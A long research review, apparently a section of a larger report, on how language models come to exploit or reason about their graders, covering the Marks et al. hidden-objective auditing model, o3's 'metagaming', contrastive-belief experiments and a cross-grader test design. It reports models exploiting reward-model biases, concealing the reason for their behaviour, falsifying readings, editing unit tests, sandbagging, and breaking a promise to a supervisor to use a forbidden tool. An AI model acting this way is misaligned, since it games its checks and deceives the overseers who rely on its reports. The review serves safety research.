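The vote was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it rejected eleven of the twelve former capitals in training for Qwen and ten for Llama. The judges came from different companies and institutes but often rejected the same right answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time.

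In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the same problem on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. More sophisticated ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Disagreement between judges can reveal errors that they do not share. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with the average score of two judges. It scored 0.307 on HealthBench, below the 0.338 of a policy trained with the better judge alone. When the researchers ignored the roughly 5 per cent of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. But this filter would miss an error that both judges made, such as rejecting a former capital.

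The five-judge vote's failure also depends on how strict it was. A looser vote would have rejected only two of the twelve training answers for Qwen and four for Llama, but Yue and Vance did not train with it. Even a judge that saw the reference answer caused losses when it had to accept only 35 per cent of answers, and Llama then refused nearly three quarters of the questions about former capitals. At its ordinary threshold that judge caused no losses, and neither did Sonnet. A jury that mixes strong and weak judges might also do better, since Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier judges were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight judges doubled that to 3.8.

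### Letting the untrained model set the answers

Since the graders' knowledge added so little on new questions, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no knowledge of its own. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 of them agreed, their shared answer became the accepted answer. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The method needs no judge, and it needs correct answers only for choosing the threshold of 20.

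Averaged over both models and all three sets of questions, these policies scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen refused only 9 per cent of the questions about former capitals, and Llama only 11 per cent.

The method fails when the model is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers were right half the time only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Requiring 20 to agree therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 closed the gap, but finding the right number takes a set of labelled questions, probably a fairly large one. With 100, the estimate ranged from 15 to 31.

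He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewarding a model for its confidence or for agreement among its own answers strengthens the answers it already favors, and that performance rises at first and later collapses. Yue and Vance fixed the vote before training, so it could not change with the policy as a self-rewarding judge can. None of the 18 runs that required 20 matching answers collapsed, but their runs lasted only 120 steps.

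### Beyond short factual answers

It is uncertain how far these results extend to other tasks. The main runs used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, answers of a few words and a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model. Without that penalty, 22 to 94 per cent of the answers to new questions changed, and in two runs with a lenient judge, Llama's accuracy fell by half even though it rarely refused. The finding that knowledge survives training therefore depends partly on the penalty. The judges' doubts also carried over to three smaller models, but more weakly.

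Both lost categories came from PopQA, where questions follow fixed templates that make a category easy to recognise. Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests, where a policy might learn to refuse a whole category of harmless requests. The judges' rejections did not cluster in any category, so the researchers trained no policy on that task.

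## A model told what reward models wrongly favour

Yue and Vance's policies exploited a judge's errors on new questions that resembled the ones the judge had marked. A policy with beliefs about its grader could also exploit an error that had never affected its own rewards. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented a list of grader errors, taught the list to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and rewarded the model for exploiting most of the errors.

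### Fifty-two invented biases

The list had 52 biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to answers that state the population of every country they mention. They supposedly give lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents set in a world where Oxford researchers had found these biases in more than 500 reward models from 20 companies. The documents included paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, and the story behind them made clear that users did not share the biases. Marks and colleagues then trained Haiku on the documents, using the synthetic document fine-tuning described earlier. On multiple-choice questions about the story, the trained model gave the correct answer an average probability of 90 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the original model.

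Next, the researchers trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases, in two stages. In the first, they told it to maximise its reward model score and to plan each answer in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, and trained the model to imitate about 74,000 of the answers. The second stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a Claude model checked each answer for the 47 behaviours and rewarded those it found. The researchers used no real reward models in this stage because these lack the invented biases and penalise answers that show them. Longer training made the answers increasingly incoherent.

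One of the 47 biases was that reward models supposedly give extremely low scores to answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training. During reinforcement learning, a quarter of the prompts tried to make Haiku reveal what it was doing, and it lost reward if it mentioned the biases. On new prompts of this kind, it mentioned them 39 per cent of the time before this training and 3 per cent afterwards.

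### Five biases that earned no reward

The documents described the other five biases too, but the training was not meant to reward them. Reward models supposedly prefer:

- Spanish answers that contain a colour word
- Chinese answers that compliment the user
- discussions of the environment that leave out climate change
- discussions of law that end by encouraging the user to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime
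- poems followed by an extra rhyme about the task of writing them.

A model that aims at whatever reward models favour should exploit these five biases, because it has read that reward models favour them, whereas a model that had learnt only the rewarded habits should ignore them. Marks and colleagues call this aim reward model sycophancy, a form of the reward-seeking defined at the start. Anthropic's summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), argues that only the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly connects the 52 behaviours. For example, being rewarded for adding chocolate to recipes gives a model no reason to mention colours when it writes in Spanish.

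To measure exploitation, the researchers gave the model ordinary chat requests and had another model check every answer against the list:

bias exploitation rate = answers in which the bias is applied / answers in which it could have been applied

If 40 answers contain a recipe and 10 of those recipes include chocolate, the rate for that bias is 25 per cent. The rate is above zero even for an untrained model, since some recipes call for chocolate. The table gives the average rate at each stage, with margins of 2 to 4 points.

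| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The rate for the held-out biases rose by 28 points, twice as much as the rate for the trained ones. The two columns cover different behaviours, some of which are easier to work into an answer than others, so the larger rise doesn't mean that the model preferred the biases it had only read about. But the held-out rate would not have risen like this if the model had learned only a set of separate habits. The model wasn't driven only by its score either, since even at the end it passed up more than half of its chances to exploit the held-out biases.

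### New biases in the prompt

The second test used biases that were not in the documents. Marks and colleagues gave the model several invented news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, and asked a question about a different article. In one example, the new bias was a preference for code blocks and the question was about solar panels. The model put the panels' efficiency figures in a code block, although they weren't code.

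A model might do this because it copies any preference it has just read about. The researchers therefore also used articles that attributed the same preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. They subtracted the average exploitation rate for these four groups from the rate for reward models:

in-context sycophancy score = rate for reward models − average rate for the four other groups

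The score was close to zero for the original model and after training on the documents. It then rose by 11 percentage points during the later training, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

This result is harder to interpret than the first. When Marks and colleagues repeated the later training on a model that had never seen the documents, its score also rose, though by less on average. They suggest that the general decline in the quality of its answers may have contributed, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the model followed articles about reward models more than articles about mathematicians.

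### Whether the held-out behaviours leaked into training

The model trained without the documents gives much clearer evidence on the five held-out biases. It had the same imitation and reinforcement learning, but its rate of exploiting those biases ended at only 20 per cent. The full training also raised the held-out rate when the researchers held out two other sets of five biases, and the rate fell when they skipped the documents. Neither the documents nor the rewards alone had much effect on the held-out biases, so the large rise came from combining them.

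The researchers filtered out imitation examples in which a held-out bias could have applied, but a manual check found a few that the filter had missed. A model that had read about the biases might learn more from those few examples than one that hadn't. To rule this out, the researchers trained another model with reinforcement learning alone, without the imitation stage, and it still came to show the held-out behaviours more often.

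During reinforcement learning, the researchers did not filter the answers, so if an answer contained both a rewarded behaviour and a held-out one, the reward reinforced both. Marks and colleagues reply that most documents discussed a single bias, so the model is unlikely to have linked two behaviours just because it had read about them together. If it did tend to produce them together, the more likely reason is that it already associated both with reward models. This is a reasonable defence of the main claim but not of the exact figure, because some of the rise from 34 to 45 per cent could be ordinary reinforcement of behaviours that were supposed to go unrewarded.

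### The replication on Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, the method Zhou used in the mathematics experiment. For each prompt, they sampled six answers, four of them with instructions to exploit the biases, and scored each answer by the number of biases it exploited. They then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. As before, they held out five biases. They tested the model on questions where the biased behaviour would be plainly inappropriate, such as a request for a recipe that should never contain chocolate.

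After DPO, the model exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more often. When the researchers instead trained it only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often than it had after reading the documents.

In the original study, imitation had raised the held-out rate from 20 to 34 per cent, so the two studies disagree about imitation. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter may have left in some answers where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, such as a Spanish answer with no colour word. Imitating such answers teaches the model to leave colours out, whereas a DPO pair in which both answers lack a colour word teaches it nothing about colours. They did not test this explanation, so the result is weak evidence that imitation in general can't give a model such an aim.

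The results of the test with new biases in the prompt mostly failed to replicate. Llama followed preferences attributed to reward models only slightly more than those attributed to other groups, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence for a general aim in Llama therefore comes mainly from the five held-out biases.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found some evidence inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature was active when Llama quoted a country's population, wrote whole numbers with needless decimals, recommended films nobody had asked about or urged the user to vote. It was also active on passages of the training documents that mentioned the Oxford study. This is more consistent with one mechanism behind many behaviours than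 with dozens of separate habits.

But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry terms and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues also don't report switching it off to see whether the biased behaviour stops. Marks and colleagues did intervene on features related to reward model bias in Haiku. This changed how likely the model was to produce biased text, but for some biases the effect was the opposite of what they expected, and they don't yet understand why.

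### Four teams of auditors

Marks and colleagues also gave their model to four teams who did not know how it had been trained, and asked them to find what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective, with between 1.5 and 31 hours of combined work. Each succeeded mainly by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the documents they received. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed after more than 70 hours. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and the documents made the task easier than a real audit because they stated the biases outright. A simple search of the data by meaning would also have found the documents. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on finding such documents. It compares a model's word predictions before and after fine-tuning, and on the Llama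 replica it found words related to at least a third of the biases, including colour words in Spanish.

### Asking the model about its aim

The model's account of its behaviour is less useful than the held-out test. Before its secrecy training, the Llama replica readily explained its odd habits by citing reward model biases and the Oxford study. This shows it could connect its habits to the biases, but it may have been repeating the documents, which gave the same explanation.

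In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later questioned the finished replica using a small add-on they had trained to make fine-tuned models describe what they have learnt. With it, the replica reported 16 of the 52 biases, including one that had been held out, but never reported aiming for high scores from reward models. The add-on had been trained to report only one behaviour per model, so it may be bad at identifying a common cause.

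Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked the replica and the ordinary Llama directly whether they had an objective to do whatever they believed reward models rate highly. The replica said no, and the ordinary Llama, which had no such training, said yes. Cooney and colleagues conclude that this Llama model has little ability to report on itself. They consider the held-out test on Haiku one of the strongest checks of a model's beliefs in the literature, and the test does not rely on the model's claims about itself.

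### What the documents supplied

Inventing the biases strengthened the test, because Haiku could hardly have learnt from ordinary text that reward models favour colour words in Spanish. The researchers therefore knew where its knowledge came from. If they had used a real bias, such as a preference for confident answers, a model might have answered confidently for many other reasons.

But along with the biases, the documents described language models that learn to exploit them and then hide the reason. Haiku might therefore have learnt that AI assistants behave this way, and the later training might have taught it to act like the assistants in the documents. It would then exploit the held-out biases to fit a description of itself, with no aim of earning a high score. The test with new biases counts against this explanation, but its effect was modest on Haiku and barely visible on Llama. Researchers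 could separate the two explanations by using documents that describe the biases but never mention a model exploiting them.

The imitation examples also came from a model instructed to maximise its score, so training on them could pass on that aim even with the instructions removed. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone makes this less of a concern. However, its reward still came from a checker that looked for the listed behaviours, which is a much cleaner signal than a real reward model gives.

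The model's beliefs were also about reward models in general, since reward models across the industry had the same biases in the story. Real reward models differ in their biases, as Fein and colleagues found with length. To exploit a quirk specific to one grader in this way, a model would need a belief about that grader.

A model could acquire such a belief from its training data, which can include papers like Fein and colleagues' that name real reward models and describe what they wrongly favour. The study is good evidence that a model trained to use this sort of information can apply it to behaviour that has never been rewarded.

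The experiment doesn't show that a model can work out its grader's biases from rewards alone. The model without the documents was rewarded for 47 behaviours and never told why, but the five held-out biases were arbitrary, so even a perfect reasoner could not have inferred them from the other 47. A fair test would need a grader whose errors have a common cause. For example, researchers could reward a model for exploiting some of the mistakes a grader makes because it only skims the answers, then check whether the model starts to exploit the others.

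## How o3 came to reason about its grader during training

Marks and colleagues had to give their model documents describing what reward models favour. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, received no such documents, but during training it began to speculate about what would score its work and how. The evidence comes from checkpoints from a period of reinforcement learning meant only to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. OpenAI published it in March 2026 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya.

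### Guesses about hidden tests

o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can read what it considered. The OpenAI study used invented scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or deceive. One sets an impossible programming task and tests whether the model will claim to have finished it. A late checkpoint wondered whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted its work and expose the way it had got around the requirements. In another scenario, the model has to log readings that exceed a limit, and it faces penalties unless it falsifies them. Here the checkpoint guessed that a language model might score how believable its answer was, or that the scoring might look for certain keywords.

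In a third scenario, the model must fill in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets, then give a copy to a safety board that can refuse those powers. The checkpoint considered changing its answers in the copy, but reasoned that a hidden evaluation might compare the two. In one attempt, it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Later checkpoints also searched their environment more often for a grader they assumed was there.

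Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this metagaming, after the term for using knowledge from outside a tabletop game to choose a move in it. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the story of the scenario. The term applies in training, tests and ordinary use, whether or not the model guesses correctly. For example, a model is metagaming if it realises that it is in an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obeying every instruction.

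### How often it happened, and why length doesn't explain it

Over this stretch of training, o3 began to write more often that it was in an alignment test. In the alignment scenarios, the share of samples where it did so rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not trained on such scenarios. The share stayed at zero in tests of engineering skill. Metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test, according to a language model that read the reasoning. At the late checkpoint, it appeared in 62.1 per cent of samples for the impossible programming task and 54.9 per cent for the log scenario.

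In the log scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention graders, can't explain that rise.

A scenario about sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, helps to rule out the possibility that o3 mentions evaluation only out of verbal habit. The model takes a quiz and learns that a high score will block its deployment. In a second version, a low score will block it. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where the model has a motive to fail. Training seems to have made o3 more inclined to bring up evaluation, but later checkpoints were not much better than earlier ones at telling real transcripts from tests when researchers asked them directly.

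### What the written reasoning leaves open

Metagaming did not bring an obvious increase in cheating. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments in this period, and the rate of misaligned actions in the survey scenario ended about where it began. Metagaming is also a broad category that includes wondering about hidden tests, which programmers do too, often because they want their code to be correct.

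Højmark and colleagues, including Schoen and Nitishinskaya, criticise using such reasoning as a measurement. They point out that a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and that the reasoning it does write often doesn't match what it does next. On tests they designed to provoke reward-seeking, an early and a late o3 checkpoint took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of samples, but reasoned about the grader in only 30 to 32 per cent.

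Between the late checkpoint and the released version of o3, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learnt to behave well for good reasons or learnt not to write such thoughts down. On the impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, to 58.3 per cent. In the sandbagging scenario, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Ordinary users would rarely encounter metagaming, since reviewers confirmed it in only about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

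### Turner's argument

A model can constantly reason about its grader without having reward as its goal. Alex Turner makes the general case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward is a number the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computation came before it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. Those routines don't have to represent the reward, and the robot doesn't have to pursue it. Turner leaves open the possibility that a policy could come to pursue reward, but argues that being trained on reward is no reason to assume that it does.

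Most of the policies described so far fit this account. Lyu and colleagues' small model went from rarely giving empty answers to giving them constantly, without any sign that it knew a judge existed. But reward can also strengthen thinking about a grader. If o3 wrote more careful code whenever it first asked what the tests might check, training would have made it ask more often. o3 could then have developed a habit of thinking about graders without any wish to please them.

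Metagaming can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the same written thoughts. Changing what the model believes about its grader gives better evidence. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues did this with four checkpoints from the same o3 run, using the paired copies described at the start.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest experiment can't show whether a model is trying to please its grader. If the model is trained on documents in which the grader prefers a certain coding style and then adopts the style, it may have done so because it concluded that other people want the style too. In trial runs by Højmark and colleagues, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a style. It decided that the leadership must support EU law, and used the style for the leadership's sake.

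They therefore set the grader against a rival in each set of documents. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other copy reads the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of answers in style A when the grader prefers A − share of answers in style A when users prefer A

The gap is positive for a model that follows its grader, negative for one that follows users, and near zero for one that ignores both. The other rivals were OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU regulations, a control that should matter little to a coding model.

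The styles were deliberately trivial: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. Neither option in a pair is more correct, so a model has little reason to choose one except that someone prefers it. The documents described what each party wanted, not how a model responded, so these models could not have been imitating behavior they had read about, as Marks and colleagues' model might have been.

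The researchers compared checkpoints by converting each share to log-odds, log(share / (1 − share)), and subtracting. A style that already appears in 95 per cent of answers has little room to increase. Log-odds adjust for this, so a rise from 95 to 98 per cent counts about the same as one from 50 to 72 per cent.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers suspect that its training was weak, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. Changes in the gap are therefore more reliable than its size in any one model.

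### The gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of the four checkpoints, covering every pair of parties, every style and both directions. They then gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's leads over users, the leadership and EU law all grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to everything it read.

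The increase varied by task. It was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks mixed with a moral dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17 per cent probability that the grader's lead over users had grown. All the checkpoints came from a single training run.

The most striking result came from a test that gave the model a moral choice. New documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who insist on honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model needs a forbidden editing tool to complete a programming task, and it can get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

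| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at nearly the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed its behaviour little, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. The documents in the second case described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the task finished, so the model became honest despite what it had read about its developers' wishes.

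The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. That makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it can't easily explain why the difference between conditions grew from 16 to 78 points. The log scenario also showed a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. But the documents described dilemmas much like these tests, so the results give little idea of how much a belief about the grader would affect honesty in unrelated work.

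### Choosing the grader or remembering only the grader

In their reasoning on four of the sets of coding tasks, the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned what users or leaders wanted or what EU law required. When they recalled anything from the documents, it was nearly always the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues describe the later model as siding with the grader over users and developers, which suggests that it considers both preferences and picks one. But many of the answers that followed the grader may have involved no conflict, because the checkpoints recalled only the grader's preference.

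The checkpoints could usually state the other preferences when asked directly, so they had learned them from the documents. The researchers argue that a model recalls best what it cares about most. That is plausible, and a model that thinks of its grader and forgets its users is worrying. But forgetting the users doesn't show that the model deliberately chose the grader over them.

In one transcript, the model deliberately chose to make a promise and break it. It recalled that the leadership treats every deception as a failure, but reasoned that an honest refusal would fail the unit tests. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it shows that deliberate choices occur but not how often.

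The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often than the early one did, which alone could have increased the grader's lead. The researchers therefore kept only samples in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. The lead still grew, but on the ten sets of tasks with an ethical conflict, at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's samples passed the filter. The researchers have not yet compared the grader with Python's official style guide, which would test whether graders have more influence only because they are closer to programming than users or executives are.

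The result was different when the researchers wrote the conflicting preferences into the prompt instead of training the model on documents. The grader's lead did not grow from the early to the late checkpoint, and in many comparisons it shrank. They conclude that prompting is a poor way to measure reward-seeking, partly because the result contradicts their expectation that reward-seeking grows during training, which is a little circular. But they also have independent reasons. The late checkpoint was generally worse at following instructions in prompts, and models sometimes treated a stated grader preference as a trap.

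### Models that had learnt to cheat

As a check, Højmark and colleagues used two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, both open-weight models, on programming tasks with unit tests, and both had learnt to edit the test files. The documents on coding style didn't mention editing tests. If the models had learnt only to edit tests, new beliefs about quotation marks or loops should have affected them no more than before Redwood's training.

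On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. When the grader was compared with users alone, the gap rose from 29 to 83. For Kimi K2.5, the average rose from 2 to 15 points. This difference matched the impression of Redwood's researchers that the gpt-oss model had learned to seek reward faster and more openly. The gaps for other coding styles also grew on these tasks, but results on other tasks were less consistent, and on one set Kimi's gaps were small or negative.

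These results and the o3 results answer part of Turner's argument, because the models had learnt to use beliefs about the grader, not only fixed habits of style. Reward may still not be their final goal. They could have learnt a working rule, such as finding out what the checker accepts and doing that, because the rule succeeded in many training environments. They could also be seeking high grades to serve another goal, such as avoiding changes to themselves. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers all of these cases, and their method can't distinguish between them.

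### Signs in newer models

Højmark and colleagues summarise related 2026 observations from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their work to match. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This last result is the most informative because it links the representation to the reward the model earned.

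Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, privately treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The 43 per cent could therefore include transcripts in which the model behaved better because it suspected a test and others in which it behaved worse.

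In a small experiment from November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured a change of this kind directly. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts in an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

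The finding is very tentative, as peralice stresses. It comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice chose the line because it had made the most revealing difference in earlier tests. A model might also read the line as a hint that its behavior matters and respond as a cooperative employee would. In a separate programming task not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in the scoring.

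Models don't always think about a grader when they cheat, either. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it has tested for cheating attempted it, often without mentioning it in the written reasoning. The models may have thought about a grader without writing it down, or they may have been following the kind of habit that Turner describes.

### A particular grader or the idea of one

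The OpenAI study found that, in the survey scenario, o3 considered a growing range of possibilities about what the environment rewarded as training went on. If o3 had worked out the errors of the graders that trained it, its guesses should have become narrower and more accurate. In the log scenario, it guessed variously that the grader was a language model judging believability, a classifier or a list of keywords. It also switched between calling the situation an evaluation and a training environment.

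Over training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common in o3's reasoning and more often referred to something outside the scenario that monitored or scored the model. Noticing these shifting meanings took extensive reading by hand. o3 also used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably.

"Redwood" is the oddest case. The evaluation organisation METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognised a test but named the wrong organisation as its source, such as Redwood Research. In the five scenarios that OpenAI studied closely, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". It seemed to use the name for almost anything connected with deception, testing or alignment, including whoever might be checking.

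The experiments with documents also suggest that o3's beliefs about its graders were imprecise. Its vague wording alone is weaker evidence, since people say "the system" about things they understand well. The documents described a fictional OpenAI code grader, and they had the most influence on the late checkpoint, which had the most experience of real graders. Precise knowledge of those graders might have made it harder to persuade. It did rate the documents as less realistic than the early checkpoint did, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 points on a 20-point scale. The evidence isn't conclusive, because real graders may ignore quotation marks, in which case training would have taught o3 nothing that contradicted the documents.

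The gpt-oss model that Redwood had trained to cheat was then trained on documents about users' preferences and asked a simple question about them. In 23 of 96 samples it gave no usable answer and instead tried to search a code repository, the web or hidden instructions, none of which existed in that chat. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to a habit of looking for information about the grader. A habit specific to one known grader would have been less likely to appear there.

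This probably reflects how developers train such models. A policy trained against one grader for hundreds of steps can gain reward by exploiting that grader's particular errors. A frontier model trains in many environments with different graders, so exploiting one grader's quirk helps only part of the time, whereas reasoning about what is being checked helps in nearly every environment. Neither study compared models trained against different graders, so this is an inference. It would be stronger if two such models speculated in much the same way about an unfamiliar task, and weaker if each model's guesses matched the errors of its own grader.

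A model with only a general idea of a grader can still fit its behaviour exactly to one grader if it finds out what that grader checks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. In another transcript, a model found a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. Neither model needed to have seen that grader before. The same tendency could have produced a different answer if the metadata or the script had contained a different grader.

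## How to test whether a policy has fitted one grader

Most of the checks described so far compared one policy's scores under two graders. The result depends on how lenient each grader is and on whether both respond equally to real improvement. Training a second policy against the second grader removes much of this dependence.

### Two policies, each scored by both graders

Start with two copies of the same model. Train one on grader A and the other on grader B, with the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps. Both graders then score both policies' answers to the same questions, and so do a held-out grader, C, and a hidden answer key. Where no key exists, human raters take its place. It helps to score the starting model's answers as well. These scores are invented:

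| Scored by | Starting model | Policy trained on A | Policy trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Grader B | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Held-out grader C | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Hidden answer key | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Statisticians call the quantity of interest an interaction:

interaction = (8.0 − 6.5) − (6.0 − 7.5) = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0

The first bracket is grader A's score for its own policy minus its score for the other policy. A's leniency raises both scores equally, so it cancels. The second bracket is the same difference under grader B, and it is negative because B scores A's policy lower. Any real difference in quality between the policies appears in both brackets, so subtracting one from the other removes it. If A's policy were truly a point better, for example, both graders would give it a point more, and the interaction would be (9.0 − 6.5) − (7.0 − 7.5), which is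 still 3.0.

Those 3 points are the total for both policies, and the starting scores suggest how to divide them. A's policy gained 3.0 points under A and 1.5 under B, and B's policy gained 3.0 under B and 1.5 under A, so each has 1.5 points that appear only under its own grader. This division is less reliable than the total. If A gives long answers higher scores and both policies learnt to write them, A would raise both policies' scores by the same amount. The interaction would stay at 3.0, but A's policy would look more fitted and B's less. For the same reason, the interaction doesn't detect any quirk of A's that both policies learnt to exploit.

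Different scales can also produce an interaction, because a grader that spreads its marks widely will exaggerate a real difference between the policies. But scale alone can't explain why each grader here gives its own policy the higher mark.

An interaction can also arise without a grading error, for example if A is the only grader that checks sources and its policy learnt to cite them properly. The answer key is used to tell the two cases apart. In the example, grader C scores the policies almost equally, with gains of 1.4 and 1.3, but the key shows real gains of 0.3 for A's policy and 1.0 for B's. B was therefore the better grader to train on, which C's scores alone would not have shown.

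### A cross measured in refusals

Published studies more often use part of this design than all of it. *QUBRIC* trained one policy under three judges but used a single outside judge to compare the results. Yue and Vance come closer to a full cross in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, but they measured refusals instead of scores.

For each pair of judges, A and B, researchers took right answers to new questions and kept those that only one of the two judges would reject. They calculated how much more often A's policies refused the questions where only A would reject the right answer than the questions where only B would. They then calculated the same difference, still A's questions minus B's, for B's policies and subtracted it from the first. The result is the interaction, which would be about zero if policies just refused hard questions.

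With judges that accepted 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers, the interaction averaged 23 percentage points and was positive in 43 of 44 pairs. It fell to 15 points when the judges accepted half of the answers, and to 3 points, barely distinguishable from zero, at their default threshold. Adjusting for the untrained model's confidence in each answer and other factors left 21 of the 23 points. Some of the effect came from whole categories, such as former capitals, but on PopQA 37 per cent of it for Qwen and 51 per cent for Llama remained after removing the average refusal rate for each kind of question. Each policy had therefore learned some of its own judge's tendencies to reject answers, including some that the obvious categories don't explain.

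The result can depend heavily on the choice of questions. In the same study, judges' extra leniency towards their own policies' wrong answers almost vanished on new questions, however strict the judge was. A cross based on those answers would show strong fitting on training questions and hardly any on new ones. Both findings would be correct, so a developer should run the cross on each set of questions and report the two results separately.

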